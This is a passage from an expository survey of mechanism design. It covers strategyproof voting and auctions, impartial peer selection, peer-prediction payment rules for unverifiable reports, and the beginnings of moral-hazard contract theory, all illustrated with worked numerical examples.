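Suppose that Ann's first choice is x and that the menu contains x and y but not z. If Bob ranks z first and y second, he gets y. If Ann prefers z to y, she would then do better to put z first, since z would win. So the menu must contain either x alone or all three alternatives. It also can't contain only x when Ann puts x first but all three when she puts y first. If it did, Bob could choose z when Ann's true ranking is y, x, z, and she could get x instead by putting x first. Either the menu always contains only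 Ann's first choice, so that Ann is the dictator, or it always contains all three alternatives, so that Bob is.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that profitable lies are not so rare that their existence matters little, at least when voters choose among three alternatives. Unless the voting rule is close to a dictatorship or to excluding one alternative, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of getting a better outcome.

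Each way around the theorem drops one of its conditions. The VCG mechanism uses payments, and it assumes that agents value money in the same way whatever the decision. Another way is to restrict preferences. Suppose five people share an office and their ideal temperatures are 18, 19, 21, 23 and 24 degrees. Each dislikes a temperature more the further it is from their ideal in either direction, a pattern that economists call *single-peaked*. If the rule sets the thermostat to the median report, it chooses 21. The person who wants 24 can't raise the median by reporting 39 or any other number, and would lower it by reporting anything below 21. The mean of the five ideals is also 21, but reporting 39 would raise it to 24.

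Groups can't manipulate the median either. To raise it, someone whose ideal is 21 or lower would have to report a number above 21, and that person would be worse off. But this solution works only when the options lie along a line, which is rare in elections.

Chance is only of limited help in designing voting rules that resist manipulation. Suppose the designer draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. A voter whose ballot is drawn gets that ballot's first choice, so honesty is best. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof rule using chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two alternatives can win. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains that only lotteries over dictators remain if the rule must also never choose an outcome when everyone prefers another. Under such a lottery, a compromise that every voter ranks second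 never wins.

### One theorem for payments and scores

Vickrey's auction and the Brier score look like unrelated inventions, but Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derived the rules for both from one theorem. Let A(t′, t) be the payoff of an agent with type t who reports t′. The theorem applies whenever this payoff, for a fixed report, is a straight-line function of the true type. Honesty is then optimal for every type exactly when there is a convex function G such that

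A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t′)(t − t′),

where d(t′) is the slope of G at t′, defined at kinks as it was for proper scores. For types with several components, planes replace the lines.

For a forecaster, t is the probability of the event, and the formula gives the tangents of McCarthy and Savage's characterization. For a bidder, t is the value of the item. If a report of t′ wins with probability f(t′) and costs P(t′) on average, the payoff is f(t′)t − P(t′), a line whose slope is the probability of winning. The slope of a convex curve never falls, so a higher report must never reduce the chance of winning. The curve also determines the payments, apart from a constant:

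P(t) = t·f(t) − ∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds + constant.

Roger Myerson published this formula in 1981. If the highest rival bid is $50, then f is 0 for reports below $50 and 1 for reports above it. A bidder who reports $70 pays $70 − $20 = $50, which is Vickrey's price. With several agents, the designer can hold the others' reports fixed and apply the theorem to each agent in turn.

The curve for this auction is flat up to 50 and then rises in a straight line. As with the V-shaped score, the bidder therefore has no reason to be precise, and someone with a value of $70 loses nothing by bidding $500. Uncertainty about the rivals' bids adds curvature, which gives the bidder a reason to be precise. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, a bid of b by someone with value v earns v²/200 − (b − v)²/200 on average. This is a quadratic scoring rule in dollars, and a misstatement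 of $10 costs 50 cents. As under the Brier score, the expected loss grows with the square of the misstatement, so small lies lose little.

The shared theorem also lets researchers use results from one field in the other. Using a technique from mechanism design, Frongillo and Kash showed that a designer gains no new proper scores by assuming that people hold beliefs only in whole percentages. They also showed that, on a convex set of beliefs, if no small lie raises a person's expected score, then no large lie does either.

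### Agents who judge one another

Researchers review proposals that compete with their own, students grade classmates on a curve, and employees rate colleagues who want the same promotion. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys rules for such cases. In an example adapted from the paper, Ana nominates Ben and Carl for a prize, Ben nominates Carl, and Carl thinks Ben deserves it. If Carl nominates Ben, the two tie and each wins with probability one half. If Carl nominates nobody, he wins outright. Rankings and grades create the same temptation, because people can gain as much by lowering a close rival as by raising themselves.

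A rule is *impartial* if no agent's report affects that agent's chance of winning. If agents care only about winning, this is the same as strategyproofness. The usual method is to divide the agents into groups and choose each group's winners using only reports from outside the group, so that an agent's report can't affect whether that agent wins.

The simplest loss is that the rule may discard the reports that matter. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) analysed a rule that assigns agents to two groups at random, picks one by a coin toss, and gives the prize to the member with the most nominations from the other group. The most popular agent is in the chosen group half the time, and on average half of that agent's nominations come from the other group. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular agent.

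*Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) analyses Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism, which raises the guarantee to one half. The mechanism goes through the agents in random order and compares nominations from those who came earlier. No impartial rule can guarantee more if agents may abstain. Suppose two agents nominate only each other. One of them, say Ana, wins with probability at most one half. If she withdraws her nomination, her chance cannot change, even though she is now the only nominee.

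Without randomness, the guarantee disappears. Alon and colleagues proved that every deterministic impartial rule with a fixed number of winners will, for some set of nominations, choose only agents with no nominations and leave out someone who has one. This holds even if all but one of the agents win. Suppose there are three agents and two winners, and the rule leaves out Cleo when nobody is nominated. Ana and Ben can each nominate Cleo or abstain, while Cleo abstains, which gives four cases. To avoid the bad result, the rule must choose Cleo in the three cases where she has a nomination. Ana's own nomination can't affect whether she wins, so she wins in an even number of cases, and so does Ben. The total number of wins is then odd, which is impossible because two winners in each of four cases make eight wins.

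The fraction of nominations that Alon and colleagues' random division loses shrinks towards zero as the number of winners grows. A designer can also do better with a good guess about who will be most popular. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) describes rules that guarantee, for example, 70 percent of the maximum number of nominations if the guess is right and 30 percent if it is wrong.

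Grouping also loses expertise, since the best reviewer for a paper may be in its author's group. If three researchers form a circle, each the only expert on the next one's work, any division into two groups puts two of them together and breaks one of the three matches. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* that with one review per paper, a careful division into two groups always keeps at least two thirds of the reviewers' total expertise, while a random division guarantees only half. They measured expertise by how well the reviewers' interests match the papers.

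The losses were smaller when Dhull and colleagues tested their methods on real data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, using the actual author lists and three reviews per paper. Their division reduced the total match by 11.7 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for a random division. In a simplified version with one author and one review per paper, the loss fell below 1 percent. If each paper has one author, using enough groups (seven for three reviews per paper) eliminates the loss, but the conference must then choose the best papers separately in each group.

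Kurokawa and colleagues' Credible Subset rule does not need to divide agents into groups. As *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) describes it, the rule starts with the k top scorers and adds anyone who would have been among them had they given no scores to others. It then draws k winners at random from this larger set, but sometimes selects nobody. With 10 grants and 5 reviews per applicant, the rule sets the chance of selecting nobody so that everyone in the larger set wins with probability exactly two thirds. If nobody is added to the top 10, there is a one-in-three chance that the agency awards no grants at all, which it would have trouble defending.

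All of these rules remove a reason to lie, but none gives agents a reason to be honest. Reviewers who can't affect their own chances may still favour friends or give careless scores. Olckers and Walsh note that because agents are indifferent between reports, there are many equilibria, some of them bad.

### Rules whose safety is easy to see

Agents who are told that honesty is best have some reason to doubt it. Li recounts that when Google began selling advertisements by auction, it wrongly claimed that its format was strategyproof. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit. Choosing when to quit is like choosing a sealed bid in Vickrey's auction, but in laboratory experiments people are far more likely to be honest in the ascending version.

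Li's explanation is that bidders in the sealed auction have to reason case by case. Suppose a bidder values the item at $40 and is tempted to bid $50. The higher bid changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to them. A bidder who doesn't work through the cases sees only that a $50 bid wins more often.

Suppose a bidder in an ascending auction values the item at $40. When the price is $30, quitting gives exactly zero, while staying in with a plan to quit at $40 gives at least zero. Once the price passes $40, staying in can only lose money. The bidder can therefore decide when to quit without considering what the others might do.

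Li compares a strategy with each alternative at every point where the two first differ. The strategy is *obviously dominant* if the worst result still possible under it is always at least as good as the best result still possible under the alternative. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if honesty is obviously dominant for every agent. The sealed second-price auction is not, because an honest bid of $40 may earn nothing while a bid of $50 may win at $10 and earn $30. It fails even though an honest bid would also have won at $10.

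Li proved that a mechanism has this property exactly when an agent can verify that honesty is dominant from a partial description of the mechanism. The description lists the questions the agent may face and the possible results, but omits how other agents' choices affect them. The property was useful in the US spectrum auction that ended in 2017, where the government offered television stations falling prices to give up their broadcasting rights. Complex software determined each offer, and most stations could not have checked it. But a station only needed to know that it could leave and keep its rights as soon as the price fell below their value.

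Obvious strategyproofness is an imperfect measure of simplicity. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant by this definition, yet strong players miss it because they must plan many moves ahead. The property is also hard to satisfy. According to *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023), the ascending auction fully settles the single-item case, but how well obviously strategyproof mechanisms can do with several items is a much harder question.

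### Collusion, false identities and dishonest designers

An obviously strategyproof mechanism gives some protection against groups that lie together. If every member of a coalition could gain by lying, then for the first member to depart from honesty, some possible result of lying would be better than some possible result of honesty, which the definition rules out. But this argument doesn't cover side payments, so bidders in an ascending auction can still pay a rival to drop out.

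The VCG mechanism lacks even this protection. Suppose history and law each claim that the library is worth 60 to them. The library then beats the laboratory by 120 to 50. Law's claim of 60 would have beaten physics without history's, so history's claim doesn't change the outcome and history pays nothing. The same holds for law. They get the library free, and neither has to bribe the other. A single department that valued the library at 40 could also get it free by registering as two departments that each claim 60.

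Peer selection is also vulnerable because two reviewers in different groups can promote each other. Alon and colleagues proved that no rule that resists manipulation by such pairs can do much better than a random draw. With 100 agents and one prize, such a rule may on average choose a winner with only 1/99 of the top agent's nominations.

The designer may cheat too. After a sealed second-price auction with bids of $70 and $50, the seller can tell the winner that the other bid was $69 and charge that. The winner cannot disprove this, because an honest auction could have produced the same price. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) call an auction *credible* if the seller cannot gain by deviating from the rules in a way that no bidder could detect from their own part of the auction. A first-price auction is credible because winners pay their own bids, which they know. An ascending auction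 is credible if the seller sets the right minimum price, since inventing rival bids to raise the price risks losing the sale.

According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Akbarpour and Li proved that no sealed-bid auction for a single item maximizes the seller's revenue while being both strategyproof and credible. Under standard assumptions about bidders' values, the ascending auction is the only revenue-maximizing auction that is both credible and strategyproof, and the first-price auction is the only one that is both credible and sealed. A designer who wants honest reports in one round must therefore either earn the bidders' trust or accept less revenue.

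Cryptography offers a partial solution. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes two-round auctions in which bidders commit to hidden bids and then reveal them. These auctions achieve all three goals if the distribution of bidders' values meets a regularity condition. But even a credible seller may not want to keep every promise it has made. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) objects that some first-price auctions depend on the seller's promise to refuse any price above a stated limit, a promise the seller would have good reason to break if it received a higher offer.

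## Theorems on paying for reports that cannot be checked

Impartial rules give a reviewer no reason to read the work. A proper score would give one if the designer could later compare each review with the truth, but this is often impossible or impractical. Nobody can check whether a restaurant was noisy last Tuesday, and a teacher who has students grade ten thousand essays doesn't have time to grade them all herself. In such cases the designer can only compare people's reports with one another. *Peer prediction* means paying for a report according to its statistical relation to other people's reports.

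### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays two people when they give the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 in the ESP Game, where two players see the same image, type words that describe it, and score when both have typed the same word. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) reports that the game has collected labels for more than one hundred million images.

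However, the rule rewards guessing the common answer. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. Few other players will know the species, so typing "lynx" is safer.

The same problem affects anyone with an unusual experience. In an example adapted from *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012), a camera model is well made with probability 0.9. A well-made model satisfies 80 percent of its buyers and a badly made one 10 percent. After a bad experience, a buyer thinks the model is well made with probability two thirds, but still expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.57. If agreeing with the next buyer pays a dollar, this buyer expects 57 cents for saying "satisfied" and 43 cents for telling the truth.

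Waggoner and Chen proved that paying for agreement can elicit the best answer according to common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on. But players may not reach that answer. In an example adapted from theirs, an animal is a dog with probability 0.40, a young wolf with probability 0.35 and an adult wolf with probability 0.25. Ann can tell dogs from wolves, while Ben can recognise only adult wolves. When Ben sees any other animal, he says "dog", because it is more likely to be a dog than a young wolf. When Ann sees a wolf, it is probably a young one, which Ben will call a dog, so she also says "dog". Since Ann now always says "dog", Ben does best to say it too, even when he sees an adult wolf. Both players end up always saying "dog", although common knowledge favours "wolf", because 60 percent of the animals are wolves.

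### Turning a report into a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the first peer-prediction method in 2005. Buyers still report only whether they were satisfied. The designer turns each report into a forecast of another buyer's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule S. The first buyer is paid S(p(x), y), where x is that buyer's report, p(x) is the probability it implies that the other buyer is satisfied, and y is the other buyer's report.

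In the camera example, the designer turns a report of "satisfied" into a forecast of 0.79 that the other buyer will also report "satisfied", and a report of "dissatisfied" into a forecast of 0.57. If the other buyer is honest, 0.57 is a dissatisfied buyer's true belief, and a proper score pays the most on average for reporting a true belief. Under the quadratic payment with a maximum of one dollar, the dissatisfied buyer expects 75 cents for an honest report and 70 cents for a lie. Honesty is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, even for people who expect to be in the minority.

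The designer needs to know the probabilities behind these forecasts, and all buyers must share them as a common prior. Miller and his co-authors suggested estimating them from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that past ratings are a good guide only if people gave them honestly without any incentive, in which case no incentive is needed.

Their own method lets buyers hold different beliefs, which the designer need not know. Each buyer states the probability that another buyer will be satisfied, once before trying the camera and once afterwards. The buyer's experience was good if the probability rises and bad if it falls. The method works only for questions with two possible answers, and the designer must be able to collect the first forecast before the buyer tries the product, as a travel site can when a customer books a hotel.

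Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. In the camera example, if one buyer says "satisfied", Miller and his co-authors' method pays the other 96 cents for saying "satisfied" and less for saying "dissatisfied". So if everyone else always says "satisfied", each buyer does best to say it too. Everyone then earns 96 cents without opening the box, while honest buyers earn 81 cents on average. An equilibrium like this one, in which reports carry no information, is called *uninformative*.

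Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that in the simplest setting, where two agents each give a yes-or-no answer to one question, every payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Laboratory tests have produced conflicting results on how readily people find such equilibria.

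### Surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the designer to know the prior. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of respondents will give each answer. A respondent who answers k receives

ln(aₖ / gₖ) + Σⱼ aⱼ ln(pⱼ / aⱼ).

Here aₖ is the share of respondents who answer k, gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is this respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents predicted. The second term is a logarithmic score for the respondent's prediction, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The designer can choose the second term's weight.

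An example with a very large number of honest camera buyers shows why this favours honesty. Satisfied buyers predict that 79 percent will be satisfied, and dissatisfied buyers predict 57 percent. If the model is well made, 20 percent are dissatisfied and the average prediction of that share was 24 percent, so the first term is −0.19 for "dissatisfied" and 0.08 for "satisfied". If the model is badly made, 90 percent are dissatisfied and the average prediction was only 40 percent, so the first term is 0.80 for "dissatisfied" and −1.77 for "satisfied". A dissatisfied buyer, who believes the model is well made with probability two thirds, expects a first term of 0.14 from telling the truth and −0.54 from lying. This buyer expects dissatisfied buyers to be a minority, but a larger one than others predict.

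If everyone says "satisfied" and predicts that everyone else will, they all score zero. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) report in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* that Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected total payment. The proof requires a common prior and infinitely many respondents. Prelec suggested telling respondents that honesty maximizes their reward, without explaining the formula. Lehmann points out that this claim is true only if everyone else is honest and the assumptions hold, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

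Witkowski and Parkes also found a version for yes-or-no questions that needs only three respondents. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes how it works. Suppose the respondents are camera buyers named Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann reports whether she was satisfied and predicts the chance that another buyer was. The designer scores her prediction against Cal's answer with a quadratic rule. To score her own answer, the designer takes Ben's prediction b and raises it by δ if Ann says "satisfied" or lowers it by δ if she says "dissatisfied", where δ is the smaller of b and 1 − b. The designer then scores this "shadow" forecast against Cal's answer too.

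Suppose Ben was satisfied, so he predicts that Cal will be satisfied with probability 0.79, and Ann was dissatisfied. An honest report from Ann lowers the forecast to 0.58, and a lie raises it to 1. Someone who knew about both experiences would put the probability at 0.76, which is closer to 0.58 than to 1. Ann doesn't need to know Ben's prediction to see that honesty is best, because her experience is evidence that Ben lacked, and an honest report always moves his forecast in the direction of that evidence. A lie moves it equally far in the opposite direction, so it ends up farther from the probability that takes both experiences into account, and the quadratic score penalizes that distance.

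Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that this version loses Prelec's protection against uninformative equilibria. If all three say "satisfied" and predict that everyone else will, their forecasts are perfect and they receive the maximum score.

### Comparing answers across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh solve this by giving each person several similar tasks. People who always say "yes" agree as often about different images as about the same image, so the designer can detect agreement that doesn't depend on the image and subtract it.

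In the simplest version, two raters judge the same image, and each also judges an image that the other does not see. Each rater gains 1 if their answers about the shared image match and loses 1 if their answers about the two unshared images match. The raters must not know which image they share.

Suppose that the correct answer is "yes" for half of all images, and that each rater who makes an effort reads an image correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Two honest raters agree about the shared image if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their answers about different images match with probability 0.5, so each rater earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. If both always answer "yes", each earns 1 − 1 = 0. If only one of them does so, or one tosses a coin, both probabilities are 0.5 and the average payment is again zero.

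More generally, if the raters' accuracies are p and q and a share h of the images deserve a "yes", honest raters expect

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)h(1 − h).

A rater who raises their accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 while the other rater stays at 0.8 therefore earns 0.24 instead of 0.18. But the incentive shrinks when one answer is rare. If 95 percent of the images deserve a "yes", two raters with accuracy 0.8 expect to earn only 0.034, so a designer looking for rare defects must multiply the payments by about five to restore the incentive.

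Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that it is an equilibrium for raters to make an effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. This holds even if raters differ in ability and use different strategies for different tasks. The proof assumes that the tasks look alike in advance and that raters who make an effort are at least as accurate as guessing. If there is also some chance, however small, that each task has a trustworthy rater who is right more than half the time, the honest equilibrium is essentially the only one.

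### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, raters may earn more by merging some of them. Suppose two students grade essays as low, middle or high. If they report honestly, both say "low" for 15 percent of essays, "middle" for 12 percent and "high" for 31 percent. They split between "low" and "middle" for 24 percent, "low" and "high" for 6 percent, and "middle" and "high" for 12 percent. They agree on 58 percent of shared essays, and their grades for different essays match 34 percent of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.24. If both call every middle essay low, these rates rise to 82 and 52 percent, and they earn 0.30.

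Shnayder and colleagues show that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works for any number of answers if one rater seeing an answer makes every different answer less likely from the other rater. This is plausible for "Does this animal swim, fly or walk?" but not for grades, where seeing one grade tends to make neighbouring grades more likely too. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 student assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

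Their *correlated agreement* mechanism removes the gain from merging by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of answers i and j, let

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

the probability that two honest raters give answers i and j to the same task, minus the probability that they give them to different tasks. The designer counts a pair as a match whenever Δᵢⱼ is positive. As before, it subtracts matches on different tasks from matches on shared ones. The designer needs to know only the signs of these numbers, not their sizes.

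Expected earnings equal the sum of Δᵢⱼ over the pairs that the raters' strategies turn into matches. When the raters are honest, this sum includes every positive Δᵢⱼ and no negative ones, so no pair of strategies can earn more. A rater who always gives the same answer earns zero on average, because the Δᵢⱼ in each row and column add up to zero. In the essay example, a low grade and a middle grade now count as a match, so honest raters earn 0.30 on average.

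But calling every middle essay "low" also earns 0.30. "Low" and "middle" match the same answers, so the graders have no reason to distinguish them. *Monkey* and *ape* may create the same problem in image labelling. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best when no two answers have the same pattern of signs. On a five-grade scale where each grade correlates positively only with itself and its neighbours, every pattern is different. In about half of the 104 course questions, no two answers had the same pattern. Shnayder and colleagues also proved that for some distributions of answers, no scoring table used in this way can make honesty strictly better than every other strategy except a consistent swap of labels, even if the designer knows the distribution exactly.

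A designer who doesn't know the signs can learn them from the reports. The designer splits the tasks into two halves and scores each half using the signs learned from the other, so a rater's answer can't affect the signs used to score it. With enough tasks, no strategy can earn much more than honest reporting.

Kong and Schoenebeck take a more general approach. They pay each agent the *mutual information* between the agent's reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about the other. Randomly changing or merging answers cannot increase mutual information. In the image example, two honest raters share 0.096 bits per image. If one rater changes a random tenth of their answers, this falls to 0.061 bits.

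Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, with an unlimited number of similar questions, honest reporting earns an agent at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the agent's peers do. This guarantee is stronger than a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It holds for a family of information measures, one of which reproduces Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule under an extra assumption.

These guarantees concern average payments, so they assume risk-neutral agents. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stricter requirement, that honesty be at least as likely as any other strategy to exceed any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers more money to less, however cautious they are. Meeting this requirement takes a simple score, so the paper concentrates on rules that average scores for agreement.

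### Correcting a noisy answer key

The methods for many tasks described so far collect answers, but a designer may want probabilities. If the truth never becomes available, the designer could score each forecast against a peer's report, but because the peer makes mistakes, a forecaster would do best to predict the peer's answer instead of the event. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) corrects for those mistakes.

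Let z be the noisy reference answer, coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let e₁ be the probability that z is 0 when the truth is 1, and e₀ the probability that z is 1 when the truth is 0. For any proper score S, the designer pays a forecast q

R(q, 1) = [(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if z is 1, and

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if z is 0.

Suppose both error rates are 0.2 and a forecaster reports 0.9. The quadratic rule would pay 0.99 if the event happened and 0.19 if it didn't. The corrected rule pays 1.257 when the reference answer is "yes" and −0.077 when it is "no". If the event happened, the reference answer is "yes" with probability 0.8, so the average payment is 0.8 × 1.257 − 0.2 × 0.077 = 0.99, the same as under the quadratic rule. The errors cancel out on average, but the payments vary more. With error rates of 0.45, the two payments would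 be 4.59 and −3.41.

The designer can estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. It collects reference answers from three peers on each of many tasks and counts how often one of them says "yes", two both do, and all three do. These frequencies give three equations in three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of events that are true. The equations have two mirror-image solutions, so the designer must also know whether more than half of the events are true. With unlimited tasks and peers, honesty is best whatever strategies the peers use, and strictly best if their reports carry any information.

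This method assumes that tasks are similar, that each forecaster uses the same strategy throughout, and that the forecasters' errors are independent given the truth. On 14 existing sets of human forecasts, Liu and her co-authors' scores tracked true accuracy better than those of other peer-prediction methods. This result supports using the scores to rank forecasters, but it doesn't test whether forecasters paid this way would be honest.

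### What no rule can do

All of these methods either assume limits on what people privately know or require the designer to know something about it. Waggoner and Chen proved that this is unavoidable when payments depend only on the reports, because no such payment rule makes honesty strictly better than lying for every possible pattern of private information.

The proof considers an expert among people who know nothing about the question. The others' reports can't depend on what the expert has seen, so the report that pays the expert best after one observation pays equally well after any other. The payments therefore give the expert no reason to reveal which observation they made.

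*Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) proves that if two of an agent's observations imply the same probabilities for everyone else's, no rule can make honesty strictly best, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. For example, if only one wine judge can tell two vineyards apart and the other judges' impressions don't differ between them, no rule can make it strictly best for that judge to report the difference honestly. If every observation implies different probabilities, a designer who knows them can always make honesty strictly best.

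Uninformative equilibria are also almost impossible to remove. If people ignore what they have seen, they are choosing reports in an ordinary game, and by Nash's theorem every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen use this to prove that any rule with a finite set of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium. The methods for many tasks can only make such an equilibrium pay less than honest reporting.

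The designer also cannot rule out a consistent swap of labels without outside knowledge. If both raters in the image example say "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes", they still earn 0.18. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no rule that works without knowledge of the prior can always pay more for honest reports than for swapped ones. Shnayder and colleagues consider such a swap unlikely in practice, because raters would have to coordinate and would gain nothing.

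### Cheap shared cues and random checks

Coordination is more worrying when it increases the agents' payments. Gao and colleagues point out that most proofs in this field assume people know nothing about a task except the answer the designer wants. In practice, a student can see how long an essay is without reading it, and a reviewer can describe a restaurant's decor without eating there.

Suppose that half of all essays are longer than 1,000 words, that length has nothing to do with quality, and that both raters in the earlier example say "yes" to the long ones. They always agree about a shared essay and agree about different essays half the time, so each earns 0.50 without any effort, compared with 0.18 for honest work. Paying for mutual information is no better, because their reports now share one bit per essay instead of 0.096. Honest work is still an equilibrium, but both raters would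 prefer the equilibrium in which they report length.

Gao and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid this problem if it uses only the agents' reports and has no knowledge of the prior. The designer can't tell which signal the agents are reporting. If a low-effort cue follows the same statistical pattern as careful judgements, agents are paid the same in both equilibria, and the cue is more attractive because it saves them effort. Liu and colleagues exclude such cues by assumption and acknowledge that if people used them to coordinate, no rule could elicit honest forecasts without access to the truth.

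Gao and colleagues' remedy is to have a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, check a random share of the tasks. A student's pay for a checked task depends on whether their report agrees with the evaluator's, and pay for an unchecked task is fixed. Other students' reports no longer affect the student's pay, so honest effort can be the best choice whatever the others do. If a task is checked with probability c, effort costs k, and a checked report earns g more on average with effort than without, effort is worthwhile when cg is at least k.

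Suppose the evaluator's accuracy is also 0.8 and the designer scores checked reports with Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula. Effort then earns 0.18 on a checked essay, while basing the report on essay length earns nothing. If effort costs 0.03, the designer needs to check one essay in six.

Suppose the designer uses peer prediction on the unchecked essays instead of paying a fixed amount. If all the students base their reports on essay length, they earn 0.50 on every unchecked essay, while honest students earn 0.15 per essay after the cost of effort. The designer would have to check 70 percent of the essays before honesty paid as much. More generally, Gao and colleagues proved that when a shared cue with evenly spread values is available, adding any of the peer-prediction rules they examined never reduces the share of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

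Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful for large crowds. How wasteful they are depends mostly on the stakes. If the designer multiplies the payments by ten, one check in sixty is enough in the example, but a teacher can't make a single peer review worth ten times as much of the course grade. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that needs fewer checks because it arranges students in layers. The teacher checks only the top layer, and peer prediction motivates each layer below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the checks give the top layer enough incentive, but every student has to know which layer they are in.

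Checks also require a trusted answer. A teaching assistant can grade an essay again, but nobody else can report whether a diner enjoyed a meal. For questions of taste, the designer can only compare people's reports with one another, and has no protection if they all judge the restaurant by its decor instead of the food.

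## Theorems on contracts that pay for measured performance

A student can save effort by grading an essay on its length, and the teacher cannot see how much effort the student made. Contract theory studies such hidden effort in many kinds of jobs. In the standard model, the agent chooses an effort e, and the designer observes only a measure x = e + ε, where ε is luck or measurement error. The designer commits to a payment s(x) for each possible value of x.

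If the agent is risk-neutral, the designer can let the agent keep all the output in return for a fixed fee, as a landlord does when renting out a farm. The agent then gains the full value of any extra work. But most workers dislike risk, and pay based on a noisy measure depends partly on luck. They accept such pay only if it is higher on average, so the designer has to weigh stronger incentives against the extra pay that risk requires.

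### Which measures to use

Suppose the agent can make a high or a low effort and the designer wants the high one. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the condition for the best contract:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − l(x)/h(x)].

Here u′ is the satisfaction the agent gets from one more dollar, l(x) and h(x) are the probabilities of the result x under low and high effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. An extra dollar means less to someone who already has more, so the left side rises with pay. Pay is therefore highest for the results that are the strongest evidence of high effort. Oddly, the best contract pays as if the designer were trying to infer the agent's effort, even though the designer already knows that an agent offered this contract will work hard.

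Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) and work by Steven Shavell in the same year established the *informativeness principle*: an additional signal improves the contract exactly when it reveals something about effort that the existing measure doesn't.

For example, suppose that locking up properly cuts an insured household's risk of burglary from 10 to 5 percent but doesn't affect how much burglars take. A burglary is then evidence of carelessness, so the household should bear part of the loss. That part should be the same dollar amount whether the burglars take $1,000 or $9,000, because the size of the loss is no further evidence of carelessness.

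The informativeness principle also supports basing pay on some signals that the agent can't influence. If every salesperson in a region sells less during a recession, an employer can use colleagues' sales to estimate how much of one person's decline is bad luck. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists consider the principle the most robust result in the field and have used it to judge chief executives' pay.

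But the principle describes an agent who decides only how hard to work. Holmström warns that comparing colleagues can stop them from helping one another or lead them to collude, and that fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions.

### Several tasks

The trade-offs are easier to calculate if pay is linear, s = αx + β. With one task, a designer who values output at one dollar per unit should set

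α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise and c″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly. If c″ is 1 and rσ² is also 1, the agent should receive half of each extra dollar of output. If the noise variance triples, the share falls to a quarter, and if the measure is perfect, the agent should receive everything. The one-task theory therefore recommends the strongest pay for whatever the designer measures best.

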